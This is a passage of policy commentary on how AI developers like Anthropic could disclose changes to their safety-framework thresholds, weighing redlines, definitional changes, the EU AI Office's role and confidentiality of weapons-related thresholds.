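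Anthropic comes closest to doing this voluntarily, with its redlines and the itemised changelog of its compliance framework. A redline doesn't always make a change's direction clear, so Zhu is too generous in writing that one would satisfy the proposed duty "mechanically". Zhu also warns elsewhere that a developer could meet the duty in form alone by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. A useful rule would require the redline and a statement of the direction of change for each threshold. It would also have to cover definitions, because a developer can move a threshold by redefining a single term.

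Regulators could start without a new law. The EU's AI Office could list the changes itself, using the updates it already receives. It would be less able to tell which past findings would change, since that often depends on unpublished test results.

Developers have a stronger case for secrecy when a threshold concerns weapons. Anthropic keeps part of its weapons threshold confidential, and publishing an exact list of changes could show an attacker which abilities matter most. But Anthropic could still disclose that the confidential part had changed, and whether the change raised or lowered the threshold, without naming any abilities.
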